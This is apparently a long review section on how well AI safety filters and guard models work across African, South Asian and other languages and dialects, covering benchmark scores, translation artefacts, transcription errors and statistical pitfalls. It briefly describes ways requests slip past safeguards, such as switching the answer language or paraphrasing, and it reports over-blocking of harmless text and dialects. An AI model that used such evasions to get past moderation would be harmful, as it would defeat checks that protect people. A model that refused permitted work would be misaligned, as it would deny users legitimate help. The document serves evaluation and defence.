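Safety tests for African languages are also scarce. The review identifies a few, including one that covers Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. TukaBench adds Chichewa and isiXhosa, among others, but excludes the languages with the least data by design. Most smaller African languages therefore remain untested. It is risky to assume that a result for Swahili applies to them, because results for Belarusian, Yoruba and Tajik differed widely within a single model. The review included only studies published in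 English, so it may have missed some local work.

### Refusals inside a persona tool

A speech model built on a language model may inherit its refusals, along with any gaps between languages. Adapting the model to read text aloud may weaken those refusals further, as probably happened with GPT-4o-mini-tts. A conventional text-to-speech engine has no such refusals, so better safety training for language models in Swahili or Tajik would not change what it reads aloud.

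If a language model drafts the script, a customer might describe a video in English and ask for the script in Hindi. Nawal and colleagues tested a similar combination with four commercial models. They made harmful requests in English, supplied a web page in another language, and told the models to answer in either English or the page's language. Requiring answers in Chinese or Hindi instead of English raised the share of harmful answers by 12.3 percentage points. For Igbo and Swahili, the average change was too small to distinguish from chance.

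To detect this effect, a company would need to test the combinations of request and script languages that its customers use, rather than check only the language of the request. It would also need native speakers to review some of the results, because Akinode and colleagues found that their AI judge agreed with people less often in lower-resource languages.

A model that passes such tests might still not enforce a persona tool's own rules. The test prompts mostly ask for help with crimes, abuse or other obvious harms, so they don't show whether a model would refuse to draft a campaign advert that the provider forbids, or a friendly message intended for use with a stolen voice.

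## Safety classifiers in African and South Asian languages

A company can use a guard model to enforce rules that a language model never learned to follow, such as a ban on campaign adverts. But guard models also tend to work less well outside English. In a test covering ten African languages, the best guard model's F1 score fell from 0.973 in English to 0.849 in the African languages, and to 0.783 when its policy was also written in an African language. Another guard model, trained on ten South Asian languages, scored almost as well in those languages as in English, but lower in six other languages.

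All of these tests used text, mostly machine translations, so they are only indirect evidence about voice and avatar generators.

### Judging chatbots in ten African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could tell if a chatbot had followed a written policy. The test material was based on questions from 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. An initiative led by Google had asked them for questions that might lead a chatbot to give harmful answers. One concerned a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them.

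GPT-5, rather than the experts, turned each question into five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond. Two other language models then wrote a test conversation in which the chatbot followed the rules and another in which it broke at least one. Google Translate produced the versions in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja (also called Chichewa), Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu.

The researchers tested each model with everything in English, then with only the dialogue in an African language, and finally with both dialogue and policy in an African language. The table shows F1 scores.

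| Model | Type | All English | African dialogue, English policy | All African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | Guard, fixed categories | 0.369 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard, fixed categories | 0.502 | 0.445 | 0.376 |
| PolyGuard 7B | Guard, fixed categories, multilingual | 0.583 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| CultureGuard 8B | Guard, fixed categories, multilingual | 0.868 | 0.699 | 0.670 |
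| Qwen3Guard 8B | Guard, fixed categories, multilingual | 0.637 | 0.303 | 0.418 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Guard, written policy | 0.821 | 0.678 | 0.754 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Guard, written policy | 0.973 | 0.849 | 0.783 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Guard, written policy | 0.951 | 0.815 | 0.520 |
| Qwen-3.1 8B | General-purpose | 0.980 | 0.687 | 0.718 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | General-purpose | 0.962 | 0.773 | 0.697 |
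| gpt-oss-20b | General-purpose | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.754 |
| Qwen-3.1 32B | General-purpose | 0.986 | 0.809 | 0.733 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | General-purpose | 0.985 | 0.876 | 0.765 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General-purpose | 0.942 | 0.803 | 0.646 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B | General-purpose | 0.984 | 0.831 | 0.806 |

A general-purpose model, rather than a guard model, had the highest English score, 0.986. Every model except PolyGuard did worse with African dialogues, but PolyGuard's scores were low throughout. Each question produced one conversation that followed the rules and one that didn't, so about half the dialogues should be violations, and a filter that flagged every dialogue would score about 0.667. PolyGuard scored below that in all three conditions, and six of the 15 models scored below it when everything was in an African language.

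Most of the guard models with fixed categories also performed poorly in English, probably because they classify text by their own categories of harm, while the test uses rules written for each question. CultureGuard did better. It missed violations most often in English, yet its F1 was highest there, so its lower scores in African languages must come from flagging more dialogues that followed the rules.

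Eleven of the 15 models did better when the policy stayed in English. For gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, translating the policy as well as the dialogue cut F1 from 0.815 to 0.520. Poor translation may explain part of the drop. An automatic check gave the translated policies an average of only 43 out of 100 in Igbo and 49 in Nyanja, although the dialogues scored above 90 in both. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded any policy-dialogue pair in which either part scored below 70, a threshold they set after native speakers of four languages reviewed 20 pairs each. They dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka, because its translations scored close to zero.

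Results also differed among the African languages. When everything was translated, a selection of the models misjudged 24% of dialogues in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The Nyanja figure is especially uncertain because only 39 dialogues passed the quality check.

The remaining translations may still contain errors, so the gap between English and the African languages may partly reflect translation quality. The English scores may also be higher than a company would see in practice, because language models wrote the violations on request.

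### South Asian languages with and without training

None of the models in UbuntuGuard had been trained on policies and dialogues in African languages. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) measured how a guard model performs after training in the languages it has to moderate. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on English and ten South Asian languages: Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam and Urdu.

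Each language had about 25,000 training examples. Google Translate produced most of them from English, but the examples about religion, caste and regional identity came from Hindi. On users' prompts, the trained model's F1 was 0.891 in English and averaged 0.879 in the other ten languages, with a low of 0.872 in Tamil. Across all 11 languages, it scored 0.881, compared with 0.819 for CultureGuard.

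These scores average the results for safe and unsafe text, so they are not directly comparable with those in UbuntuGuard. Within IndicGuard, though, the gap between English and the trained languages is small.

Bramhecha and colleagues then tested six languages that they had left out of training:

| Language | F1 on users' prompts | F1 on models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 0.839 | 0.843 |
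| Assamese | 0.829 | 0.841 |
| Maithili | 0.806 | 0.828 |
| Sanskrit | 0.791 | 0.816 |
| Dogri | 0.769 | 0.805 |
| Konkani | 0.753 | 0.781 |

The paper puts the loss at roughly 4% to 8%, but the Konkani score on prompts is 0.127 below the average for the trained languages. All six languages belong to the same family as Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, which probably helped, so the results are weaker evidence about unrelated South Asian languages such as Santali.

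Bramhecha and colleagues also report that IndicGuard blocked 58.57% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones in XSTest, an English test of over-blocking. These figures don't fit the standard XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. Together with the overall share blocked (58.44%), they match a count of 449 harmful prompts and one harmless prompt, with 263 blocked. If the researchers ran the full standard set, at least 63 of the 263 blocked prompts were harmless, because the set has only 200 harmful ones. The false positive rate would then be at least 25% (63 of 250).

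### How translated prompts can flatter a filter

Many multilingual safety tests are translated from English prompts. Translation is cheap and makes languages easier to compare, but a filter may do better on translated prompts than on what customers write.

Translated prompts keep the subjects of the originals. A filter can handle American subjects in Hindi and still miss an insult based on caste. IndicGuard's average F1 on models' responses was somewhat lower for culturally specific material (0.825) than for general harms (0.869), even though the culturally specific material was also translated.

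*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a guard model from the US company Astroware AI, reports that translation models turned terse or slangy requests into polished prose unless told to preserve the style. Real customers misspell words, mix languages and write Hindi in Latin letters. A filter trained only on standard sentences may miss forbidden voice or avatar scripts written that way.

The training and test material may also come from the same source. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model partly on translations from WildGuardMix, an English collection of prompts and chatbot replies. They built their test, PolyGuardPrompts, by translating the same collection's test items. Their best model scored 0.871 on harmful requests, well ahead of Llama Guard 3 at 0.680, but it had the advantage of training on material from the same collection.

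Kumar and colleagues also used real conversations between people and chatbots for training. Sexual content and sex crimes were the most common harms in these conversations, whereas non-violent crime and hate were most common in WildGuardMix. A filter's score on the translated collection could therefore be a poor guide to its performance on real traffic. Ai2's *PolygloToxicityPrompts* similarly argues that testing models with translated datasets leads researchers to underestimate how much toxic text the models generate.

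Translation can also make a filter look worse than it is when a harmful prompt becomes harmless but keeps its old label, as happened with the Bengali question about warming up a car. This seems to have been uncommon in the sample that reviewers checked for PolyGuard. Their majority verdicts on the originals and translations agreed closely (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual reviewers agreed with one another much less (0.46), so deciding what counts as harmful was a bigger problem than translation.

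### A large drop between two test sets

*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Ant Group, compared guard models on two multilingual tests, PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 0.84 on PolyGuardPrompts and 0.52 on RTP-LX, while WildGuard's was 0.77 and 0.55. Bai and colleagues describe RTP-LX as real toxic prompts collected in several languages, so the lower scores look like evidence that translated tests such as PolyGuardPrompts overstate how well filters work.

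However, *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) is also mostly translated. It started with about 1,000 English prompts taken from Reddit. Professional translators adapted them into their native languages, replacing American references with local ones where they could. For most languages, the researchers then added only 50 to 100 locally written prompts.

PolyGuardPrompts mainly tests whether a filter can recognise requests for harmful help, while RTP-LX contains toxic language such as insults and attacks on people's identity. HaloGuard's evaluation left out RTP-LX because an insult by itself isn't a request to a chatbot. A company that sells synthetic voices has more reason to test for insults, because its customers may want them read aloud.

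The proportion of harmful items differs as well. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 43% of prompts in PolyGuardPrompts are harmful, compared with about 75% in RTP-LX. The same figures give approximate error rates:

| Guard model | PolyGuardPrompts: miss rate | PolyGuardPrompts: false positive rate | RTP-LX: miss rate | RTP-LX: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
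| WildGuard | 36% | 2% | 61% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | 25% | 3% | 65% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 13% | 9% | 17% | 29% |

Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its loose setting allows controversial text, and its strict setting blocks it. The fall from 0.84 to 0.52 applies only to the loose setting. The strict setting fell from 0.88 to 0.86, but it wrongly flagged 29% of the permitted prompts in RTP-LX. Because so many prompts in the set are harmful, a filter that flagged everything would also score about 0.86.

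When WildGuard judged chatbots' responses instead of users' prompts, it scored 0.50 on PolyGuardPrompts and 0.86 on RTP-LX, so RTP-LX is not simply the harder test.

Comparing languages within RTP-LX measures the effect of language better, because the task and most of the content stay the same. Kumar and colleagues did this for several filters. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.485 in English and 0.449 in the other languages, so its poor result had little to do with language. OpenAI's omni-moderation fell from 0.875 to 0.741. DuoGuard, whose developers had evaluated it in only four widely used languages, fell from 0.918 to 0.505.

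The locally written prompts in RTP-LX would be the best material for testing whether translated prompts make a filter look better than it is. They contain no profanity, relate to local culture and are hard to translate into English. A multilingual list of toxic words flagged an average of 24.3% of RTP-LX's toxic prompts, and did worse on the locally written ones than on the adapted ones. Bai and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two kinds, so their results can't show how much the filters' scores depend on translated material.

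### Wrong labels and wrongful blocks

A filter's score also depends on whether the test labels are right. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed 1,420 apparent mistakes by its guard model on English tests. It attributed 731 (51.5%) to wrong test labels and 648 to the model, and left 41 undecided. By its count, labelling errors accounted for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false positives. In one apparent miss, the test had labelled a request for a joke about men as harmful.

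After these corrections, the miss rate of the smaller version of HaloGuard fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. The lower figure is probably too generous, because the developers judged their own model against their own policy. They also reviewed only the cases where the model disagreed with the label, so some of its apparent successes may have depended on wrong labels. A company with stricter rules might agree with some of the labels the developers rejected.

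PolyGuardPrompts copies its labels from English, so a mistaken label is repeated in all 17 languages. Such mistakes would affect each language's score similarly, so they are unlikely to explain a large gap between languages.

HaloGuard's main problem outside English was wrongful blocking. In the "Indic" group, the smaller version wrongly flagged 68.5% of permitted prompts, compared with 22.1% in English, and missed 5.8% of harmful ones. The larger version wrongly flagged 60.7% of permitted Indic prompts, compared with 16.1% in English, and missed 9.3% of harmful ones. The Indic figures probably describe Hindi alone, because the overall averages match a calculation over the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, where Hindi is the only Indic language.

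An early version of HaloGuard learned to treat non-Latin scripts as a sign of harmful content because its developers had translated only the harmful half of the training data. It rated a Chinese sentence about nice weather as almost certainly harmful. Adding translated harmless examples reduced this effect but didn't remove it. The developers also trained HaloGuard on seven African languages, but their table of results by language group has no row for them.

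### Translating scripts into English before filtering

A provider could translate every script into English and use its best English filter, rather than build one for each language. UbuntuGuard gives a rough upper limit on the benefit. With perfect translation, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B should judge dialogues in African languages about as well as English ones, which would raise its F1 from 0.849 to 0.973.

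The UbuntuGuard and HaloGuard studies did not test translating text into English before classifying it. UbuntuGuard's dialogues would make that test too easy because Google Translate produced them from English. Translating them back would restore some of the original English wording, which wouldn't happen with a script that a customer wrote in Hausa.

Translation adds delay and cost to every script, including harmless ones, and it can fail badly. When HaloGuard's developers translated their English training data, one provider's model fell into repetitive loops in over 27% of its Yoruba output. Models also refused to translate some harmful prompts, typically 5% to 20% per language. In one case, a refusal in Swahili got past a keyword check and entered the training data as harmless text. In a moderation system, the same mistake could lead the filter to check a polite refusal while the voice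 generator read out the original threat.

These failures occurred in translation out of English, so they may be less common in translation into English, which a provider would need. A second model is not always a reliable check for them. In a trial with Amharic, a checking model rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful prompts, although manual review and a separate check for refusals found them accurate.

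Even fluent translation can lose the part of a sentence that breaks a rule. An ethnic slur may become the neutral name of the group, and a local euphemism for violence may become an ordinary verb. Bai and colleagues rechecked all their translated training examples because translation can weaken harmful intent or change the correct label. Other sentences are offensive only in some places. De Wynter and colleagues note that an innocent-looking question about a monarch's role could lead to an answer that offends people in Thailand. To catch this, an English filter would need a rule about the subject as well as a good translation.

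Translation may also increase false positives. *Aya Model* (2024) translated harmless English prompts into other languages and ran the translations through an automatic toxicity scorer. The scorer had rated only 0.3% of the English originals toxic. Among the translations, it rated noticeably more toxic in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in ten other languages. Either the translations or the scorer could have caused the difference.

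Translating a script before filtering it is therefore most promising for languages that have good translation software but weak filters. A provider could also leave the script in its original language and write the policy in English, which worked well for most models in UbuntuGuard.

### Recognition errors in transcripts

A provider needs speech recognition when a customer uploads a recording for dubbing or when a model produces audio without a transcript. The filter then receives the recognition software's transcript, including its mistakes.

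As an illustration, suppose the software correctly transcribes 70% of forbidden phrases in some language, and the filter flags 80% of those. If the filter never flags a garbled phrase, it catches 56% of all forbidden phrases (0.70 × 0.80). A filter that uses context might still flag some garbled phrases, and catching a third of them would raise the total to 66%.

Software can reach that 70% while getting most individual words right. If it transcribes each word correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get every word of a seven-word phrase right about 70% of the time (0.95^7).

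Translating the transcript before filtering adds another source of error. If 90% of the correctly transcribed phrases keep their forbidden meaning in English, the system in the example catches about 50% (0.70 × 0.90 × 0.80) instead of 56%. A dubbing service may already have an English translation to check, but errors in the original transcript will affect that translation too.

UbuntuGuard and IndicGuard used only text, which had no speech recognition errors, so the same filters would probably score lower on speech transcripts. Training a filter on text with realistic transcription errors can recover some of the loss, as it did for AudioGuard.

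A provider would probably need to repeat that training for each language, because the typical mistakes differ. In Yoruba, for example, words with different meanings can differ only in tone, and a transcript without tone marks doesn't distinguish them. To measure the combined miss rate, the provider could ask native speakers to record forbidden scripts and count how many the whole system catches. It could also have them record permitted scripts, to measure how often a recognition error turns an innocent phrase into one the filter blocks.

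## Whether filters judge words or meaning: five systems in eleven languages

A filter that relies on particular words will miss threats that avoid those words and block harmless sentences that contain them. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that existing filters make both mistakes for this reason. They tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system was reliably worse than native speakers at separating veiled hate from harmless sentences that resemble it.

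Tests on reworded versions of the same text have had mixed results. Rewording often changed the verdicts of some older guard models but rarely changed those of several newer models. All of these tests used text, and most used hate speech, so they are indirect evidence about voice and avatar generators.

Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which develops software for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. Harding is a co-founder and Kingston is an adviser, so all three stand to gain if their argument is widely accepted. They did not test any Tuteliq products. Others can check their counts because they used public test sentences and released their code.

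### One cause for two errors

Sabadin and colleagues trace both wrongful blocking and missed harm to filters that judge what a message looks like instead of what it does. Researchers usually treat the first as a fairness problem and the second as a lack of coverage. If Sabadin and colleagues are right, changing the blocking threshold can't solve either problem. A company that blocks less to stop penalising a dialect will also miss more of the abuse aimed at people who speak it.

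*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) presents a test that can expose this weakness. It has 3,728 short English sentences in 29 groups, and many of the harmless sentences closely resemble hateful ones. "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants" differ by one word. Others share an offensive word. One sentence uses an old insult for gay people to sneer at someone, and another uses it in a proud statement about fighting for rights. A swear word expresses contempt for women in one sentence and enthusiasm for an idea in another.

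Röttger and colleagues tested two research classifiers and two commercial services. All four correctly classified at least 98% of the harmless swearing, but only 18.5% to 39.5% of the sentences in which people used a slur about their own group in a friendly or proud way. Such uses of slurs are less common in training data than harmless swearing, which probably explains the difference. Google's Perspective wrongly flagged 84% of the sentences that quoted hate to condemn it.

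Commercial filters still missed implicit hate and flagged harmless statements about groups in 2024, when *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of them. Amazon's service missed 8.1% of the hateful comments in a collection of mostly explicit hate, but 51.9% in a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate. Between the same two collections, the miss rate of Google's Perspective rose from 20.9% to 75.4%. Google's other moderation service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. Words that name a group often appear in abuse, so a filter can learn to treat them as signs of it.

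### Dialects

The same thing can happen with dialects. Sabadin and colleagues cite research from 2019 in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Some of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data. They called fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect the writer was probably using.

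In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) measured how dialect affects filters for image generators by having GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 prompts in five English dialects. One open-source filter wrongly blocked 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate barely changed for Indian English and fell by 7.5 percentage points for Jamaican English. Random typing errors that altered the prompts about as much had almost no effect, so the filter was reacting to something about the dialects and not just to unfamiliar text.

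OpenAI's moderation service made the opposite mistake. It flagged 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English, but the rate was 3.1 points lower in African American English and 4.6 points lower in Jamaican English. In German, it flagged 31.9% in the standard language and 24.1% in Bavarian. One filter could therefore wrongly block speakers of African American English while another gives them weaker protection from harmful content.

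Sabadin and colleagues point out that these are varieties of English, the language with the most training data, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that the shortage may be a large part of it. When they trained a filter only on standard English, its false positive rate in the dialects differed by an average of 11.5 points. The difference shrank to about 0.1 points when just 1% of the training examples were in dialect.

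That remedy would probably be harder in practice than it looks. The retrained filters classified almost everything correctly, but their training and test prompts came from the same machine-written collection, which would be less varied than real speech. No native speakers checked the dialects.

### Comparing the systems with native speakers

Sabadin and colleagues used HateCheck for English and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) for the other ten languages. The multilingual version omits reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalent. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked its sentences.

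The comparison used two sets of sentences in each language. The hateful set had 138 to 145 sentences that demean a group without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless set had 882 to 973 sentences that look more hateful than they are, such as condemnations that quote hate. The three guard models classified all the hateful sentences but, in most languages, only a sample of about 418 harmless ones.

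The simplest system was a keyword list taken from HurtLex, a dictionary of offensive words in more than fifty languages. The second was a toxicity classifier trained on fourteen languages. The other three were guard models: two versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard, with 7 billion.

For each system that produces a score, the table shows how likely it was to rate a randomly chosen hateful sentence as more harmful than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect system 1. This measure doesn't depend on where a company sets its blocking threshold. The keyword list and the native speakers gave only yes-or-no answers, so their figures are the average of their accuracy on the hateful sentences and their accuracy on the harmless ones.

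| Language | Native speakers | Keyword list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
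| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

PolyGuard in Dutch and all three guard models in French were the only four combinations that did not do reliably worse than the native speakers. The standard in French was low, because the French annotators labelled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful.

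The larger guard models did much better than the small one in nine languages, raising the average there from 0.65 to 0.81, but remained close to guessing in Arabic and romanised Hindi. The gap between the best and worst languages therefore grew from 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.29 for the larger one and 0.33 for PolyGuard. A company that upgraded its filter after looking only at the average would probably miss that customers in two languages had gained almost nothing.

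PolyGuard's training data included both Arabic and Hindi. The Hindi text may have been mainly in Devanagari script, whereas the test used Latin letters. The toxicity classifier scored higher on romanised Hindi than on any other language, so Latin script does not necessarily prevent a filter from working on Hindi.

Error rates at each system's normal threshold show how misleading it can be to report only one kind of mistake:

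| System | English: harmless blocked | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless blocked | Arabic: hate missed | Romanised Hindi: harmless blocked | Romanised Hindi: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% | 57.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% | 22.7% | 72.1% |
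| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The keyword list blocked nothing in romanised Hindi because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari. A report that covered only false positives would make this look like perfect fairness, since the list blocked no harmless sentences.

The test was deliberately difficult. The harmless sentences often contain offensive words and the hateful ones do not, so a system that looks only for such words should do worse than guessing, as the keyword list did in English. Ordinary hate speech is easier to detect, so these error rates are a poor guide to how the systems would handle it.

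Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems decide largely on form. The results for the keyword list and the classifier fit that conclusion well, but the guard models' results have other possible explanations. A model that barely understands romanised Hindi would score about 0.5 whether it judged form or meaning. The guard models are also designed to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, which may treat quoted hate differently from HateCheck. Some models respond to more than vocabulary, since GPT-4o-mini-audio refused most of the hateful English sentences in which software had found no toxic words.

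### Gaps that arise by chance

Comparing the best language with the worst exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose a filter has a true accuracy of 80% in all eleven languages, and researchers test it on 100 items in each. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The highest and lowest of the eleven results will differ by about 3.2 standard errors on average, or about 13 points, by chance alone.

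Testing 400 items per language would halve the expected gap to just over 6 points, but adding languages would increase it. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, with a true error rate of 10% and 100 items per language, the expected gap also grew with the number of languages, from 3.4 points for two to 9.2 for ten and 11.1 for twenty.

A standard confidence interval for the gap doesn't solve the problem. One common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the test results. In the simulations, its 95% intervals never included a true gap of zero, and they included a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time.

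Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results among the languages thousands of times and recording how large a gap appears when language can't matter. They shuffled whole templates in their own test because many sentences came from the same template, with only the name of the group changed. Each language had only about 20 templates for veiled hate, so large gaps were likely to appear by chance.

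The gaps in missed hate were still too large to be accidental. The gap was 68.6 points for the larger Qwen3Guard, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, and 39.3 points for PolyGuard, compared with 12.7. Both gaps remained larger than expected by chance when Hindi was left out.

They did not apply this check to the growth in the gap between the small and larger guard models. Chance seems unlikely to explain it, though, because the scores rose by at least 0.11 in each of the nine other languages and by no more than 0.04 in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

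Their finding about PolyGuard in Arabic is weaker. They report that it blocked more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language and also protected people poorly there, and they present this as one language suffering both failures. But the gap between languages in PolyGuard's wrongful blocking was 12.3 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6, so Arabic's place at the top of that ranking may not reflect a real difference.

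Sabadin and colleagues estimate that researchers need about 200 test items per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10 points above the others, and about 800 to detect a difference of 5 points.

### The same text in different words

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) measured how often a filter changes its verdict when the same text is reworded, which HateCheck can't show because it compares different sentences. It tested six open guard models: two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. Pinneri and Louizos had a language model paraphrase each chatbot answer several times, then checked whether any paraphrase received a different verdict from the original.

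Rewording mainly led guards to miss harm. Of the answers that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe, while fewer than 1% of the answers it had confidently rated safe had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe.

These figures overstate how often a single paraphrase would succeed. If each paraphrase had a 10% chance of changing the verdict, at least one in a set of five would change it about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5). Rates such as 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest there were few confidently unsafe answers to begin with.

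Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. The researchers checked them with a small language model. Of the sentence pairs it accepted as equivalent in a standard collection, people had rated only 64% as very similar. A stricter setting raised this share to about 92% but rejected most genuine paraphrases.

Particular words can also cause false positives. One guard scored a polite refusal at 0.98 out of 1 for safety. It scored another refusal, which mentioned "unsafe conversations", at only 0.41 and classed it as unsafe.

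Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. The average rate of changed verdicts fell for every model, from 44.5% to 24.7% for the larger Llama Guard and from 35.0% to 6.5% for the smaller ShieldGemma. The guards also missed harmful answers less often in unusual styles that this training had not included. But three of the six became more likely to reject harmless answers in those styles, so a company that trained its filter this way would need to check that the filter wasn't penalising dialects more heavily.

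A change of style can greatly affect a safety judge's verdicts even when people see no difference in harmfulness. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports how judges rated chatbot answers put into three styles. One style raised the miss rate by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's safety judge, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. Another slightly improved the accuracy of every judge tested.

Newer models have been more consistent. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), researchers added remarks to 600 chatbot replies that changed their tone but not their content. The remarks reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's and at most 0.6% of the other language models'. However, one addition that went beyond tone reversed 10% to 15% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts.

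Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, compared rewording with translation directly. They tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent may take its next action, such as sending an email. They reworded the user's request in English in six ways and translated it into five languages. They also made a trivial change to the spacing to see how often verdicts changed for no good reason.

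Rewording the English text changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards by at most 1.4 percentage points more than changing the spacing did. Translation had a larger effect on small guards. For the nine with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the effect exceeded that of spacing by an average of 1.5 points in French and 4.4 in Amharic. After translation, some mid-sized guards blocked more harmless actions, while several small guards missed more harmful actions.

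This is weaker evidence about scripts than it first appears, because the researchers changed only the request and not the action being judged. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, but it also gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request, so it could reach them without the reworded text. A filter that checks scripts for a voice generator has only the reworded text to judge.

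Translating the text a model judges can change many more verdicts. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five language models classify Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then classify English translations of the same posts. The label changed for 15.9% to 31.6% of posts, depending on the model. Each model judged between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts harmful in English but normal in Urdu. Translation errors probably account for some of this. In a smaller check of three models, labels changed for 12.0% to 15.2% of posts with Google Translate and 19.2% to 24.8% with a weaker translation system.

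If a model relies on words, it should also reject harmless requests that use the vocabulary of harmful ones. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tested this with 150 harmful prompts and 150 harmless ones that used the same sensitive words. A small reasoning model with standard safety training refused both kinds at nearly the same rate. This is the clearest example among these studies of words outweighing purpose, although the refusals came from the model itself and not from a separate filter.

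### Whether behaviour is easier to recognise

Sabadin and colleagues also propose that filters should look for harmful behaviour, such as asking for secrecy, demanding payment or isolating someone from their family. People do these things in every language, so a filter that recognised them should work more evenly across languages than one that relies on vocabulary. They did not build or test such a filter, and they found no public test set, in any language, that pairs harmful and harmless versions of messages used in grooming, coercion or scams.

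Results on hate speech are a poor substitute for such a test. A fraudster using a cloned voice would probably write like the friendly romance-baiting messages, not like these test sentences. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, so the results may understate the problem for languages such as Tajik or Igbo.

Some behaviour is also impossible to recognise from a message alone. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of someone telling a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about their chats. This could be part of grooming if the sender is an unknown adult, but it is harmless if the sender is an older sibling planning a surprise present. Even a filter that interpreted the words perfectly would need information about the sender and recipient.

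A chat platform may have that information, but a voice generator usually has only the script and its customer's account. Collecting more context would help, but Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that it would also expose more private conversation to automated analysis. They also accept that a system must understand a language before it can recognise behaviour in it, so their approach would still need training material and native speakers in every language a company supports.

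## Automated and human review at Synthesia

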